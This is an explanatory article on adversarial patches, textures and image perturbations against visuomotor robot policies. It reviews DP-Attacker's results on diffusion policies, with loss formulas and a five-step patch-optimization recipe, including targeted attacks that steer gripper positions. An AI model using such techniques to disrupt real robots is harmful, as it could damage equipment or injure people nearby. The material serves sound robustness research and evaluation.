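# Adversarial patches, textures and distractors against camera-driven robot manipulation policies

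## Pixel-to-action robot policies and adversarial patches

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns camera images, often together with readings of the robot's joint positions, directly into robot actions. An adversarial patch is a flat pattern optimized by computer to disrupt a neural network when the pattern appears in its input image. Researchers built the first such patches in 2017 to fool image classifiers. Since 2024, they have also used patches, repainted objects and deliberately placed clutter to attack visuomotor policies that control robot arms.

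*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) tested an adversarial patch on a simulated arm that lifts a can out of one bin and puts it into its compartment in another. Without a patch, the arm succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. The patch was a thin square laid at a random spot on the table, filling about 5% of the camera image. With random noise on the square, the arm still succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts. With a pattern optimized against this particular policy, it succeeded in only 8 of 50, although the arm, the task and the network's weights were unchanged.

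### From camera image to action chunk

Chi, Xu and colleagues had trained and released the network that failed in this test as part of *Diffusion Policy* (2023), and its layout is typical. It receives small images, 84 by 84 pixels, from two cameras. Many robots pair a fixed scene camera with a wrist camera that moves with the arm. An image encoder (here a separate small convolutional network for each camera) compresses each image into a list of numbers called features. The policy joins these lists, usually adds the robot's joint positions, and passes the result to a second network, which produces a series of actions such as target positions for the gripper. Ordinary motor controllers then carry out the actions.

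The software does not record at any step in this chain that a can is in a particular place. A patch therefore only has to shift the features far enough that the policy outputs the wrong actions. It does not have to pass for a can or hide one.

An action chunk is the short sequence of actions that a policy predicts at once. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used chunks to limit compounding errors. These occur when a slightly wrong action takes the arm to a position that the training data never covered, which makes the next prediction worse and moves the arm further off course. A policy that predicts *k* steps at a time makes *k* times fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift. Chunks also stop the policy from wavering between different ways of doing a task. If an arm can push a block by going round it on the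 left or the right, a policy that chooses again at every step may alternate between the two and make no progress.

Executing the whole chunk, however, would keep the arm moving for longer without new images. In the can task, the policy predicts 16 steps, executes 8, drops the rest and takes in new images. Chi and colleagues tried several lengths and found 8 best for most tasks, since longer runs made the robot slow to react. They executed 6 steps at ten per second on a real arm that pushed a T-shaped block, which left 0.6 seconds between predictions. Zhao and colleagues instead ran their network at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions. Both designs are closed loops, because each action changes what the camera captures next and so changes later actions.

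### How the policies differ

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, a person moves a pair of small arms by hand, a larger pair mirrors the motion, and the system records images and joint positions 50 times a second. The network learns to predict the person's movements from the images. About 50 demonstrations, or ten minutes of data, were enough for success rates of 80–90% on tasks such as slotting a battery into place.

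A diffusion policy is usually a product of behaviour cloning too, but it generates its actions in an unusual way. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the camera image, until a sequence of actions remains. Write *O* for the image features and *A<sup>k</sup>* for the unfinished actions with *k* steps to go. One step is then

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

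where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $A^k$, the constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the correction, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Because the starting point is random, the policy can go left in one run and right in another if the demonstrators did both. It encodes the image only once, however, and the same features enter every step. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, point out the consequence: repeated denoising cannot correct an error that comes in through the features, because those features steer the denoising. Chen and colleagues optimized their square to spoil the noise estimate itself.

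Flow-matching policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, turn random noise into actions by following a learned velocity field. The network computes a direction, the program takes a short straight step in that direction, and this repeats until the actions are finished.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that take images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output robot actions. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it on large collections of robot demonstrations. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5 as examples. The categories overlap because some VLAs use a diffusion or flow-matching component to produce the actions.

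A world action model combines action generation with a learned prediction of how the scene will change. It is typically built from a video model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes it from a VLA by its training, which covers future images as well as actions rather than actions alone. Designs differ in what they do at run time. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a cascade in which one network predicts the upcoming video and a second works out the movements that would produce it. DreamZero predicts video and actions together while the robot moves. Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and outputs only actions at run time, according to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026).

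### Adversarial examples, textures and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. In the classic form every pixel changes by so little that a person notices nothing. The method borrows from training. To train a network, a computer works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and runs the same calculation on the pixels. Projected gradient descent repeats this many times. With *L* as a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its aim, and δ as the change to the image, each round computes

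$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L),\; -\sigma,\; \sigma\right)$$

The step size α is small, and the clipping (the "projection") keeps every pixel within σ of its original value. In their attacks on whole camera images, Chen and colleagues ran 50 rounds with σ set to 3% of the brightness range.

Perturbations of this kind are fragile. They suit one exact image, and a change of angle or lighting often destroys them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes a pattern for its average effect over many sampled positions, angles and lighting conditions:

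$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P\left(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d\left(t(x'),t(x)\right)\right] < \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the original pattern, *T* is the collection of transformations, *t* is one random draw from it, and *P* is the probability the classifier gives the attacker's chosen class. The constraint keeps the altered object looking like the original to a person. An attack on a robot policy still averages over the transformations but replaces the class probability with a loss on the actions.

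The transformation can be an entire rendering step, which wraps a surface colouring round a three-dimensional shape and shows it from a random viewpoint. This produces an adversarial texture, which is an optimized colouring for an object whose shape stays the same. Athalye and colleagues printed a toy turtle this way and photographed it 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. Making a texture work across a wider range of conditions requires changing the pattern more, and the texture is robust only to the conditions the attacker anticipated.

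In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They let the pattern take any colours within a small region, and averaged over random background photographs, positions, rotations and sizes so that the patch would work in scenes the attacker has never seen. When they put the printed sticker next to a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was far less effective than the patch.

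Their explanation was that a classifier must pick a single label for a picture with several things in it, so it learns to find the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. They expected that in systems that label each object separately, a patch would not affect how the rest of the picture is labelled. That reasoning does not directly apply to a policy, which does not pick a label and is supposed to attend to the can. Experiments were needed to find out whether patches would work on robots.

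### Attacks on robots and game players before 2024

The first attacks on trained policies were in video games. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) altered the screen images fed to networks that had learned to play four Atari games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.1% of the brightness range cut the score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, so no object in front of a camera could produce it. The paper showed that policies are vulnerable, but left open whether anyone could exploit this from outside the computer.

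In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested a printed patch on a small toy robot that had learned to drive around inside a pen without hitting the walls. They fixed the patch in the robot's field of view and turned the robot to 50 different angles. The attack worked from 55% of the angles with the patch straight ahead, but from only 33–48% when the patch was moved slightly to one side, up or down.

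In the same year, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, attacked an industrial arm that picks a card out of a person's hand. The arm used an object detector to locate the card and hand-written rules, rather than a visuomotor policy, to close the gripper once the location had held steady for two seconds. The attackers stuck a printed patch on the card. Attacks meant to cause any failure succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Attacks meant to make the gripper close on the person's hand succeeded in 5 of 20, and in the other 15 the gripper still missed the card. In some failures the detector drew the right box, but the patch made its predictions too unstable to trigger the two-second rule. A pixel-to-action policy has no such rule, so it lacks a safeguard that an attacker would otherwise have to get past.

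### Terms for comparing attacks

The percentages in these cases are hard to compare, partly because the attackers know different amounts about the target network. A white-box attack uses the target network's own weights, while a transfer attack uses a pattern built on a different network. Huang and colleagues found that attacks weaken when transferred, and weaken more when the two networks were trained with different algorithms. Brown and colleagues' sticker had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

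The attacker's aim matters at least as much. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any failure, while a targeted attack is meant to cause a chosen action or make the robot go to a chosen destination. Results for the two differed widely in the trials on the card-picking arm.

Patches also differ in realism. A digital overlay is pasted into the image before it reaches the network, as when Yin and colleagues inserted patches into the camera stream. A rendered patch, such as the square near the can, is a surface inside the simulator, subject to its perspective and shadows. A printed patch is a real object in front of a real camera.

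Most results so far come from simulation, and three task sets recur:

- robosuite supplies the can task and other tabletop jobs for one or two arms.
- LIBERO is a collection of household-style tasks that come with written instructions, which makes it a common test for VLAs.
- ManiSkill is a separate collection of manipulation tasks with its own physics simulator.

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate is the share in which the attack achieves its aim, but papers differ on which trials they include and what they count as success. In tests on still images, Jia and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the detected centre of the card moved at all, and the smallest such movement was half a pixel.

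Even a fair success rate doesn't show whether the optimization caused the failures or whether any strange object would have. A random-patch control tests this by repeating the trial with an unoptimized patch of equal size. In the can task, the noise square reduced the number of successes in 50 attempts by only 4, while the optimized square reduced it by 41. The result was different in Tool Hang, a robosuite task requiring more precise movements, in which the arm inserts an L-shaped bar into a base and hangs a tool on its tip. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the policy with a different internal architecture on this task. It succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts on a clean table, 6 with the noise square and 1 with the optimized square. Without the noise result, this would look like one of the most effective attacks in their study, but random noise alone produced 37 of the 42 lost successes.

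## Why a moving robot is a different target from a single photograph

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if one photograph gets the wrong label. A robot policy makes many predictions during a task, each from new images. Between predictions, the camera may move, the light may change, and the arm may cover part of the patch. The robot can also correct an earlier mistake. Most of these differences make an attack harder, but some help the attacker, and a test on a single recorded image misses nearly all of them.

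### Camera motion

An object of length *L* at distance *d* spans *fL/d* pixels when it faces a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses this standard formula to study patches on vehicle roofs photographed from the air.

A square patch with sides of length *s* at distance *r* therefore measures *fs/r* pixels each way. Tilting it by an angle θ leaves one side unchanged and shortens the other by a factor of cos θ, so its area in pixels is

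$$A \approx \left(\frac{f s}{r}\right)^{2}\cos\theta$$

This is an approximation because it treats every part of the patch as equally far from the lens, which is inaccurate for a large patch held very close.

Take a 10 cm patch and a focal length of 200 pixels, which corresponds to an image 224 pixels wide with a field of view of just under 60 degrees:

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Size in the image | Area | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
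|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 0° | 25 × 25 pixels | 625 pixels | 1.2% |
| 80 cm | 70° | 25 × 8.6 pixels | 214 pixels | 0.4% |
| 25 cm | 0° | 80 × 80 pixels | 6,400 pixels | 13% |

A patch lying on the table keeps the same size and shape in a scene camera's image throughout a trial, so an attacker who knows the camera's position can optimize for that one view. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the patch's size and shape in its image may change during a single reach.

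Distance also removes detail. If the pattern is a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells, about ten cells in each direction blend into one pixel at 80 cm, and about three at 25 cm, so only coarse shapes remain visible from far away. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the pattern during optimization, so that the attack cannot rely on detail the camera won't record.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how viewpoint affects printed adversarial patches. They optimized patches to make a classifier output a chosen label, stuck them on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. Within one metre, the attack worked in 62.6% of photographs taken less than 15 degrees from head-on, 30.2% of those between 15 and 45 degrees, and 0.2% of those beyond 45 degrees.

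A digital overlay, made by warping the flat pattern to fit each view and pasting it into a clean image of the scene, predicted 59.9% success for the steepest close-up views, where the printed patches succeeded only 0.2% of the time. The overall averages, 51.7% predicted and 45.3% measured, hid this error. Angle alone did not determine the outcome, since between one and three metres the printed patches worked in 66.9% of photographs taken beyond 45 degrees. With only seven scenes, one or two objects may account for much of the difference between these results and the close-up ones. Even so, a wrist camera often takes close, slanted views of the table, where the overlay was most misleading.

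Awkward views also cause failures without any attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that a cut-out figure of a person was detected less reliably with distance even when it carried a random patch or no patch. For untargeted attacks, Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate for the same views without the patch from the failure rate with it.

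The effect of a patch also depends on how much the policy relies on the camera that captures it. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs trained on recordings of real robots in a realistic simulator, randomly shifting either the scene camera or the wrist camera while the robot put a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials with the scene camera shifted, but only 60% with the wrist camera shifted. The corresponding figures were 45% and 25% for the related π0-FAST, and 50% and 10% for the earlier π0. Each percentage comes from about 20 trials, but all three models did worse when the wrist camera was shifted. An attacker may therefore gain more by disturbing the wrist view, although a flat patch's appearance also changes most in that view. These tests used no patches, so they don't measure how easily a pattern could exploit a policy's reliance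 on either camera.

### Light, shadow and ink

A digital patch has exact pixel values, but the colours a camera records from a printed patch depend on the lighting and the camera's own adjustments. Automatic exposure gathers light for longer or amplifies the signal when the image gets darker, and automatic white balance rescales red, green and blue to remove a colour cast. Because both adjustments apply to the whole image, they can correct for a general dimming of the room, but not for a shadow that the arm casts across half the patch or the reflection of a lamp on glossy paper.

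Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, showed how much a camera can compensate for dimmer light. An SO-101, a low-cost arm with a front camera and a wrist camera, had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations: the action-chunking policy of Zhao and colleagues, a diffusion policy, and the VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5. Each policy made ten attempts in normal light and ten in low light.

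The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, although the light on the workspace fell from 519 to 45 lux, a factor of 11.5. The cameras' automatic exposure probably compensated for the dimming, since average image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Cowling did not test this by repeating the experiment with the exposure locked. Because the policies received hardly any dark images, the experiment does not show that they can cope with them. It is also too small to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in success rate.

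No patch was present, but the same adjustment would brighten a patch along with everything else. Dimming the room is therefore unlikely to be much of a defence when the cameras adjust automatically.

In the same study, Cowling accidentally ran the diffusion policy's low-light block twice, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded 7 times out of 10 in both runs, but the outcomes matched for only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as expected by chance. A difference of one or two successes between a patched and an unpatched block of ten is therefore weak evidence that the patch affected the policy.

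In a simulator, a change of lighting can reach the policy without any such correction. Yang and colleagues varied the lighting and surfaces in the same two tasks they used for the camera tests, with these success rates:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
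| Different backgrounds | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Different table textures | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |

The paper describes the models as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90–100%, but only π0.5 stays in that range across all four lighting changes. The table has no row for unchanged conditions, so it is unclear how many of π0's failures were due to the light. π0 completed only 5% of trials across the full 120-task benchmark. The rows on backgrounds and table textures work much like a random-patch control, since they show how policies respond to unfamiliar patterns that nobody has optimized.

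When light does cause failures, it seems to do so by making objects harder to locate. In *RoboLight* (2026), a diffusion policy was tested on a real robot under lights of different colour, direction and intensity. Larger prediction errors went with lower success at individual stages of the task, although each figure came from only 20 trials per task. Automatic camera settings are not always best for the robot either. A humanoid policy in *LEGS* (2026) succeeded in 23 of 60 trials with the fixed exposure and white balance its developers had calibrated it for, and in 18 of 60 with automatic settings, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

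*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a printed patch became less effective against a detector as the light got stronger. An attacker can prepare for this by including bright light among the conditions sampled in expectation over transformation (EOT).

Printing is a separate obstacle because it changes a patch's colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. According to *TRAP* (2026), which attacks VLAs, a purely digital design generally stops working once printed. *TRAP* addresses this by photographing a printed colour board, training a small network to predict how each digital colour will look to the camera, and optimizing the patch through that network.

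Limiting a patch to printable colours from the start does not necessarily weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues optimized one patch with an evenly spaced set of colours and another with only printable ones. The printable version did better against three of six networks that outline vehicles, and worse against two of four detectors. It made one detector, RetinaNet, miss 5.1% of the vehicles it had previously found, but an unoptimized control design of the same size made it miss 3.4%, so two-thirds of the apparent effect came from having any decal on the roof.

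### Occlusion

A patch on the table may be in full view at the start of a trial but half hidden when the gripper closes, which is when an error of a few millimetres matters most. The robot's forearm can block a scene camera's view of the patch. The gripper's fingers cover part of a wrist camera's view, and the object covers more as the hand approaches.

A patch's closeness to the camera can make up for its being partly covered. If the gripper hides 60% of the 10 cm patch at 25 cm, 2,560 pixels remain visible, about four times as many as the whole patch occupied at 80 cm.

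To optimize a patch in simulation, the attacker has to reproduce this covering. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, render the adversarial object separately from the rest of the scene and merge the two images with a mask:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = (1 - M)\odot I_{\text{sim}} + M\odot I_{\text{diff}}$$

Here $I_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's image, $I_{\text{diff}}$ is the image of the adversarial object, and *M* is 1 at pixels where the object should appear and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

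Depth-tested compositing is a general way to compute such a mask. For each pixel, the simulator supplies the distance to the nearest surface. The program calculates the distance to the patch along the same line of sight and sets *M* to 1 only if the patch is nearer. A patch lying flat on a table needs a small tolerance, because the patch and the table are almost equally far from the camera. Only visible pixels affect the loss during optimization, so a pattern optimized over many moments of a task comes to depend on the parts of the patch that the arm seldom covers.

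If a patch is overlaid on the camera image without a depth test, it covers the gripper even when the gripper should be in front. This exaggerates the attack because the pattern stays whole where the gripper would partly hide a real print, and because the policy may need to see the gripper to line up the grasp. Pasting in a random patch the same way would show the harm from covering the gripper, but not the advantage of keeping the optimized pattern whole.

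### Feedback

A wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next, but in a closed loop a wrong action affects every later one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly this can go for behaviour cloning. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator encountered. If the task lasts *T* steps and a bad step costs at most 1, then

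$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where *J*(π) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) is the demonstrator's. The square comes from compounding errors: each of the *T* steps carries a probability ε of a mistake that spoils up to *T* steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would add an average cost of 0.2, while the bound allows 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do show this quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no training method can avoid it without further assumptions. Growth is linear rather than quadratic if the demonstrator could recover from any wrong action within a few steps and the policy's error rate stays low in the situations its own mistakes produce.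 To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues let the policy act, had the demonstrator label the situations it reached, and retrained it on them.

When a robot's actions are continuous, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable, because an imperfect policy keeps reacting to the consequences of its own errors (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks prevent this if the robot is stable without the policy. An arm is usually stable in this sense if its motor controllers hold it to commanded positions. The effect of each disturbance on a stable system fades, so small disturbances cause only limited drift.

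These theorems concern a policy's ordinary errors. A patch can add errors that all point the same way, and a toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates why that matters. Suppose the patch pushes the gripper 2 mm off course at every step, and the policy removes a fraction *c* of the current offset *x* at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-c)\,x_t + 2\ \text{mm}$$

| Illustration | Offset after 50 steps |
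|---|---|
| Pushes in one direction, no correction | 100 mm |
| Pushes left or right at random, no correction | typically about 14 mm |
| Pushes in one direction, policy removes a fifth of the offset each step | 10 mm |
| Pushes in one direction, policy removes a fiftieth of the offset each step | about 64 mm |

Random pushes mostly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps (for 50 pushes of 2 mm, 2 × √50 ≈ 14 mm). If the policy corrects one fifth of the offset at each step, the offset can never exceed 10 mm, because at that point the correction cancels the 2 mm push. An error of 10 mm might not stop an arm from lifting a can, but it could easily ruin the insertion in Tool Hang. This may partly explain why plain noise did so much more damage in that task.

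Action chunks help the attacker somewhat in this example. If the policy plans the same correction but executes eight steps before seeing a new image, it cannot respond to the 16 mm of error that builds up in the meantime, and the limit rises from 10 mm to about 19 mm. The patch also only has to work in one image out of eight.

The policy keeps correcting the arm's course after the patch leaves the camera's view, so an arm that is 10 mm off course at that point is only about 1 mm off ten steps later. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they attacked a policy with a wrist camera. An object optimized only to disrupt the robot's actions lost its effect once it was out of view. They then optimized the object to attract the gripper, which kept the object in view.

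An attack therefore has to persist through much of the task, suppress the correction or misdirect it to defeat a policy that corrects itself. If a patch makes the policy act as though the can were 100 mm from its real position, the same correction of one fifth of the remaining error per step will move the gripper 89 mm towards the wrong place in ten steps.

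## The first patch attack on diffusion policies

Chen and colleagues posted their attack on diffusion policies, DP-Attacker, in May 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. They knew of no earlier attack on such policies in robotics. DP-Attacker includes both faint changes to the whole camera image and the patch that stopped a simulated arm from moving a can. The attacker needs the network's weights and the demonstrations it was trained on, and both are public for the networks Chen and colleagues tested.

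### Attacking the noise estimate instead of the actions

The most direct way to attack a policy is to run it on an altered image, compare its actions with good ones, and change the pixels so that the gap grows. Chen and colleagues write this "end-to-end" loss as

$$L_{\text{end-to-end}} = -\left\| \pi(I') - A^{*} \right\|^{2}$$

Here *I′* is the altered image, π(*I′*) is the action sequence the policy generates from it, and *A\** is a good sequence for that moment. For a targeted attack, the minus sign disappears and a sequence the attacker chooses replaces *A\**.

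The expensive part is the gradient, which describes how the actions would respond to a change in each pixel. The image features *O* enter at every one of the *K* denoising steps. If $f_k$ is the step that turns $A^k$ into $A^{k-1}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dA^{0}}{dO} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{k-1}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial O}, \qquad J_j = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial A^{j}}$$

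where $A^0$ is the finished sequence and each matrix $J_j$ describes how the output of step *j* responds to its input. To evaluate this sum, the computer has to run the network *K* times, store the intermediate results, and work back through all of them. With 100 denoising steps and 50 rounds of projected gradient descent, a single image would take 5,000 network runs forwards and as many backwards.

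The gradient is also noisy. The policy starts from new random noise each time, so a gradient computed for one draw may not work for the next. The policy may also take different routes on different runs, so its actions can be far from *A\** even without an attack.

Chen and colleagues avoid the chain by attacking one denoising step at a time. They take a good action sequence, add noise $\varepsilon_k$ of a randomly chosen strength *k*, and pass the result to the network together with the features *O′* of the altered image. The network's job is to estimate the added noise, and the attacker changes the pixels to make that estimate as wrong as possible:

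$$L_{\text{untargeted}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\left\| \varepsilon_\theta(O', A^{*}+\varepsilon_k, k) - \varepsilon_k \right\|^{2}$$

This is the policy's training loss with the sign flipped. Each gradient needs only one run of the network, because adding noise to a known sequence gives a half-finished input directly.

The targeted version uses the attacker's chosen actions and drops the minus sign:

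$$L_{\text{targeted}} = \mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\left\| \varepsilon_\theta(O', A_{\text{target}}+\varepsilon_k, k) - \varepsilon_k \right\|^{2}$$

Lowering this loss makes the network estimate the noise as if the chosen actions were right for the scene. Each denoising step removes the estimated noise, so the sequence moves towards those actions.

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Lift, a robosuite task in which the arm picks up a small cube. They changed every pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range and ran 50 rounds of optimization for each prediction. The denoising network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They also tried the end-to-end loss with DDIM, a shortcut that reduced the chain to eight steps.

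| Attack on the whole image | Time per prediction | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Random noise | – | 50 |
| End-to-end, full chain, untargeted | 70 s | 50 |
| End-to-end, full chain, targeted | 67 s | 26 |
| End-to-end, eight steps, untargeted | 6.5 s | 45 |
| End-to-end, eight steps, targeted | 5.8 s | 12 |
| Noise estimate, untargeted | 1.8 s | 31 |
| Noise estimate, targeted | 1.3 s | 1 |

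Attacking the noise estimate was about 40 to 50 times as fast as attacking through the full chain, and it did more damage. The extra damage may not extend to every task, because on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a marked area, all three targeted methods reduced the average score from 0.75 to 0.11.

Targeted attacks did more damage than untargeted ones in all three pairs. This is probably because the target was the maximum value in every action dimension, so the errors pointed the same way throughout a trial.

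An attack that computes a new perturbation for every image needs this speed. Even 1.3 seconds would be too slow for the real arm used by Chi and colleagues, which had 0.6 seconds between predictions, though a simulation can pause during the computation. An attacker prepares a patch in advance, so there is no such time limit, but fast gradients still allow averaging over many more images and positions.

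With pixel changes limited to 6% of the brightness range, the targeted whole-image attack brought the predicted gripper positions in the can task to within 5 cm of a chosen point. Yin and colleagues later described earlier attacks on robot policies as attempts to disrupt the policies. That description fits DP-Attacker's patches better than its whole-image attacks. The patch algorithm also has a targeted version, but the DP-Attacker paper reports results only for untargeted patches.

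### How the patch is made

The patch starts as random noise. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a recorded camera image and the action sequence that the demonstrator carried out at that moment.
2. Pick a noise level at random and add that much noise to the actions.
3. Pick a random affine transform, which can shift the patch by up to 40% of the image's width or height, rotate it by up to 45 degrees, and slant it by up to 50 degrees. Paste the transformed patch over the image.
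4. Run the network and compare its noise estimate with the noise from step 2.
5. Work out how the loss would respond to each pixel of the patch, move every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the result to the valid brightness range.

The program used batches of 64 images and made ten passes through the full set of demonstrations. Step 2 picks every noise level equally often. This may not be the most effective choice, because *DRIFT* (2026), a later patch attack on flow-matching VLAs, found the largest deviations when it attacked the earliest denoising steps.

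For the can, Lift and Square tasks (in Square, the arm puts a square nut over a peg), the patch was 17 by 17 pixels in an 84 by 84 image. It covered 4% of the image, slightly less than the 5% given in the main text. The attack consisted of 867 numbers, three colour values for each of 289 pixels. For Tool Hang, the patch was 50 by 50 pixels. The paper gives the image size for this task as 84 by 84 too, but its figure of 4.3% coverage implies an image about 240 pixels wide.

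The random transforms are a limited form of expectation over transformation. They leave the patch's size fixed and include no changes in lighting, blur or printed colour. Pasting also puts the patch in front of everything, including the gripper.

The tests were more realistic than the optimization. Chen and colleagues rendered each pattern as the surface of a thin box, 6 cm square, on the simulated table. The box could be anywhere on the table in three tasks, but in Tool Hang it always lay at the top left, where the camera would capture it. The arm's wrist camera could also see the box, although the program had optimized the pattern only for the side camera. Some of the lost successes may therefore be due to what the wrist camera saw.

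### What the random patch explains

On each of the four tasks, the team tested two versions of the policy, one with a convolutional denoising network and one with a transformer. Every entry below is the number of successes in 50 attempts.

| Task | Denoising network | No patch | Random-noise patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Convolutional | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lift | Transformer | 50 | 45 | 41 |
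| Can | Convolutional | 49 | 45 | 8 |
| Can | Transformer | 46 | 47 | 22 |
| Square | Convolutional | 47 | 40 | 36 |
| Square | Transformer | 46 | 27 | 17 |
| Tool Hang | Convolutional | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Tool Hang | Transformer | 43 | 6 | 1 |

The can task gives clear evidence of an adversarial effect with both networks. The transformer version lost 24 successes with the optimized patch and none with a random patch.

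The other tasks give much weaker evidence. Across all eight networks, the optimized patches removed 172 of 371 successes, and random patches removed 83. Of the 89 additional losses from optimization, 62 were in the can task. In the remaining six rows, the optimized patches removed 27 more successes than random patches did, out of 300 attempts. Most of those gaps are four or five successes in 50, which could be due to chance if the attempts are independent. The gap of ten for the transformer on Square is borderline.

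In Tool Hang, the transformer policy was extremely sensitive to the noise square on the table but not to noise in general. It still succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts when Chen and colleagues added faint random noise to the entire camera images, changing pixels by up to 3% of the brightness range, compared with 6 for the square. The demonstrations presumably contained nothing like the square. The paper reports no test with a plain grey square of the same size, which would have shown whether the pattern mattered or whether any extra object on the table would have had the same effect.

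On Lift, the convolutional policy succeeded in every attempt despite the patch. It also scored 50 out of 50 under each of the four kinds of whole-image attack at the 3% budget. The transformer policy failed in 49 of 50 attempts at the same task under the strongest of those attacks. Lifting a small cube from an open table may leave room for error, but that alone cannot explain the convolutional policy's results.

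Whole-image attacks generally did more damage than patches. On Square, a single faint perturbation, fixed in advance and added to every image, left the transformer policy with 2 successes in 50, compared with 17 under the optimized patch. On Tool Hang, the convolutional policy's successes fell from 40 to 0 with a fixed perturbation and to 24 with the patch. An attacker who can only put an object on the table therefore has a harder job than one who can alter the camera feed.

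### Evidence that the image encoder is the weak point

Earlier research on image-generating diffusion models had traced successful attacks to the encoder, the component that compresses the image. Chen and colleagues suspected that attacks on robot policies also succeed because of the encoder. For 1,000 training images, they measured how far the encoder's features moved under random noise and under a targeted attack with the same 3% limit.

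The attack moved the features much further than random noise did. The team compared the two on two convolutional policies, one for the can task, where the attack worked, and one for Lift, where it failed. They concluded that successful attacks go together with large disturbances of the encoder. The denoising network then receives a misleading description of the scene and estimates the noise incorrectly.

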